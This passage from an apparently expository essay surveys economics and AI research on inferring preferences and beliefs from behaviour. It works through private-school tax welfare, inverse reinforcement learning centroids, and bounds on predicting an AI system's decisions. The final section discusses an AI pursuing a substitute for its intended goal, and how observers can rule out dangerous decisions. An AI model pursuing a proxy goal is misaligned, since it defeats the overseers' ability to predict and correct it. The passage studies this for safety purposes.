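However, the calculation counts every departure from the action that is best on average as a loss. In the economists' derivation of softmax choice, she stays out of the gym in some months for reasons the observer cannot see, such as an injury. With those reasons counted, her own choices are worth 9.3, and keeping her in the gym permanently would leave her 1.3 worse off. The observer cannot tell from her behaviour which derivation is right, and so cannot tell whether the machine would help or harm her.

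When a prediction is not identified, an analyst can still report the range of possible answers. In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026) calculate such ranges under mild assumptions, such as positive entry costs and profits that rise with demand. They apply the method to a 2007 study of export subsidies, which found that subsidising export revenue gave the highest net return and subsidising the cost of starting to export gave the lowest. This ranking holds under weaker assumptions than the original study made, but only if what a firm recovers when it stops exporting is the same in all circumstances. Without that assumption, subsidising the cost of starting to export could be the best policy.

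### Welfare without knowing what people noticed

*Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* shows that an analyst can sometimes measure the harm from a price rise without separating attention from preferences. The harm is measured as the payment that would make a person as well off as before the rise. One application is the 20% tax that Britain imposed on private-school fees in January 2025.

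Suppose families choose between a free state school and two private schools, and a tax raises the private fees from £10,000 to £12,000 and from £20,000 to £24,000. To find how many families £3,000 would compensate, we can imagine giving every family £3,000 while charging £12,000 for the cheaper private school and £23,000 for the more expensive one. A family choosing the more expensive school would have as much money left as if there were no tax. A family choosing either of the other schools would have as much left as if it faced the tax and received £3,000.

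Each school is therefore available on its old terms or its new terms with compensation, whichever are better. If a family picks the more expensive private school, it prefers that school's old terms to anything it could have after the tax with £3,000, so it needs a larger payment. If it picks another school, £3,000 is enough. So if 95% of families would choose the state school or the cheaper private school, £3,000 would compensate 95% of them. Repeating the calculation for other amounts gives the whole distribution of losses.

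The analyst doesn't need to know which schools each family considered, because the family makes this comparison among the schools on its own shortlist, and the tax can harm it only through those schools. In the paper's model of fully attentive families, each family considers every school but ranks the ones it originally overlooked below all the others, whatever they cost. This model yields the same demand and the same losses.

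The result assumes that a family's shortlist does not change with the tax or the payment, that having more money left over always makes a given choice better, and that ties are negligible. The analyst must also know what families would choose at the imagined prices and incomes. Usually no family has faced exactly those, so the analyst needs suitable variation in past prices and incomes, or a defensible extrapolation, to estimate these choices.

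If higher prices make people drop options from their shortlists, demand gives only bounds on their losses. In one of the paper's examples, the price of a product rises from zero and a known share of people stop considering it. Suppose the new price is £1 and the share is 10%. The other 90% keep buying and lose £1 each. Demand is the same whether the product was worth £2 or £100 to those who stopped considering it, but the average loss is £1.10 in the first case and £10.90 in the second.

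These calculations measure what people lose from a price change, given what they notice, but not what they would gain by noticing more. If the person who takes option A 40% of the time faces a tax that raises A's price by £1, she loses nothing on the 60% of occasions when she takes B anyway, and at most £1 on the others. This holds whether she takes B because she overlooks A or because she likes A less. But a display that makes sure she sees A helps her only if she had been overlooking it, so we can't measure its benefit without knowing what she notices.

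### Acting on a central reward function

A machine may have to act in a new environment before anyone can collect more data. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, divide existing methods for this situation into three groups. Some pick any reward function that fits the data, though it may be wrong. Others minimise the worst-case loss, which can make a machine too cautious. A third group minimises the average loss over the reward functions that fit, as does their own method.

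A policy's value is linear in the reward, so its average value over a set of reward functions equals its value under the average reward function. The policy with the smallest average loss over the set is therefore the best policy for that average reward function, which Lazzati and Metelli call the centroid.

The analyst has to choose a bounded set of reward functions to average over, which is difficult because the full set that fits the behaviour is unbounded. In the gym example, the deposit could be any amount, including a negative one (a payment for joining that she returns when she leaves). The central reward function has no deposit if the analyst allows deposits from −9 to 9, but a deposit of 9 if the analyst allows deposits from 0 to 18. Once half of all applications fail, a machine that plans perfectly for her would keep applying under the reward function with no deposit, but would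 never apply under the one with a deposit of 9.

One common choice is to let every reward lie between −1 and 1 and treat all combinations as equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli show that this makes some policies more likely than others before any behaviour has been observed. In the gym example, someone who never errs has four possible policies. With a discount factor of 0.9, never switching is the best policy for only about 3% of the reward combinations. Lazzati and Metelli reshape the set so that every policy starts out equally likely. This removes the bias, but equal weights are still an assumption, and a doubtful one for people, since few would join and leave a gym in alternate months.

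They derive formulas for the centroid under three models of behaviour, one in which the expert acts optimally and two in which the expert chooses by softmax, and prove that an algorithm can estimate it efficiently from recorded behaviour. Their simulations compare the behaviour their method produces with the expert's. The proofs concern how accurately the algorithm estimates the centroid, and cannot show that the true reward function lies near it.

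The method also requires the analyst to know which model of behaviour is right. Assuming flawless choice rules out any mistakes by the expert, while assuming softmax choice allows only random ones. If the analyst instead allowed every kind of planner, the set would contain the negative of each reward function in it. Each pair would average to zero, so the machine would have nothing to optimise.

### Predicting an agent whose beliefs are unknown

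Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an AI system whose goal is known but whose beliefs are not. They assume that the system maximises its expected utility and is grounded, meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where people observed it. They ask which decisions an observer can rule out in a new environment.

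In the main example, a medical system chooses between two treatments. For the 40% of patients whose blood pressure is at a particular level, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. The system must now choose treatments for people who take another drug that holds their blood pressure at this level.

The 40% who would have been at that level anyway contribute 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to treatment 1's advantage in overall success rate. The records don't show how the treatments would work at that level in the other 60%, so the system may believe that this group contributes anything from −0.6 to 0.6. The total advantage it attributes to treatment 1 can therefore be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, and the observer can't rule out either choice. If the drug fixed blood pressure at a level that 80% of patients already had, with the same success rates, the range would be 0.2 to 0.6, and the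 observer could rule out treatment 0.

Bellot and colleagues prove that these bounds are exact for changes that fix a variable at a known value, and that observing the system in additional environments can narrow them. But if the system learns that something has changed without learning how, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any decision. The bounds also widen if the system pursues a substitute for its intended goal. If the substitute counts at least 90% of recoveries as successes, the lower limit for treatment 1's advantage falls from −0.4 to −0.64. With no known connection between the two goals, the limit is −1 and the records provide no information.

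Where these bounds exclude a dangerous decision, they provide a safety guarantee even though they don't reveal exactly what the system believes. Correcting the system's decisions is harder. Grounding implies that the system makes no mistakes about the effects of its decisions in the original environment. In the new environment, the records leave the true effects of the treatments as uncertain as the system's beliefs. An observer who saw the system choose treatment 0 for patients on the second drug could not tell from those records whether the choice was a mistake.
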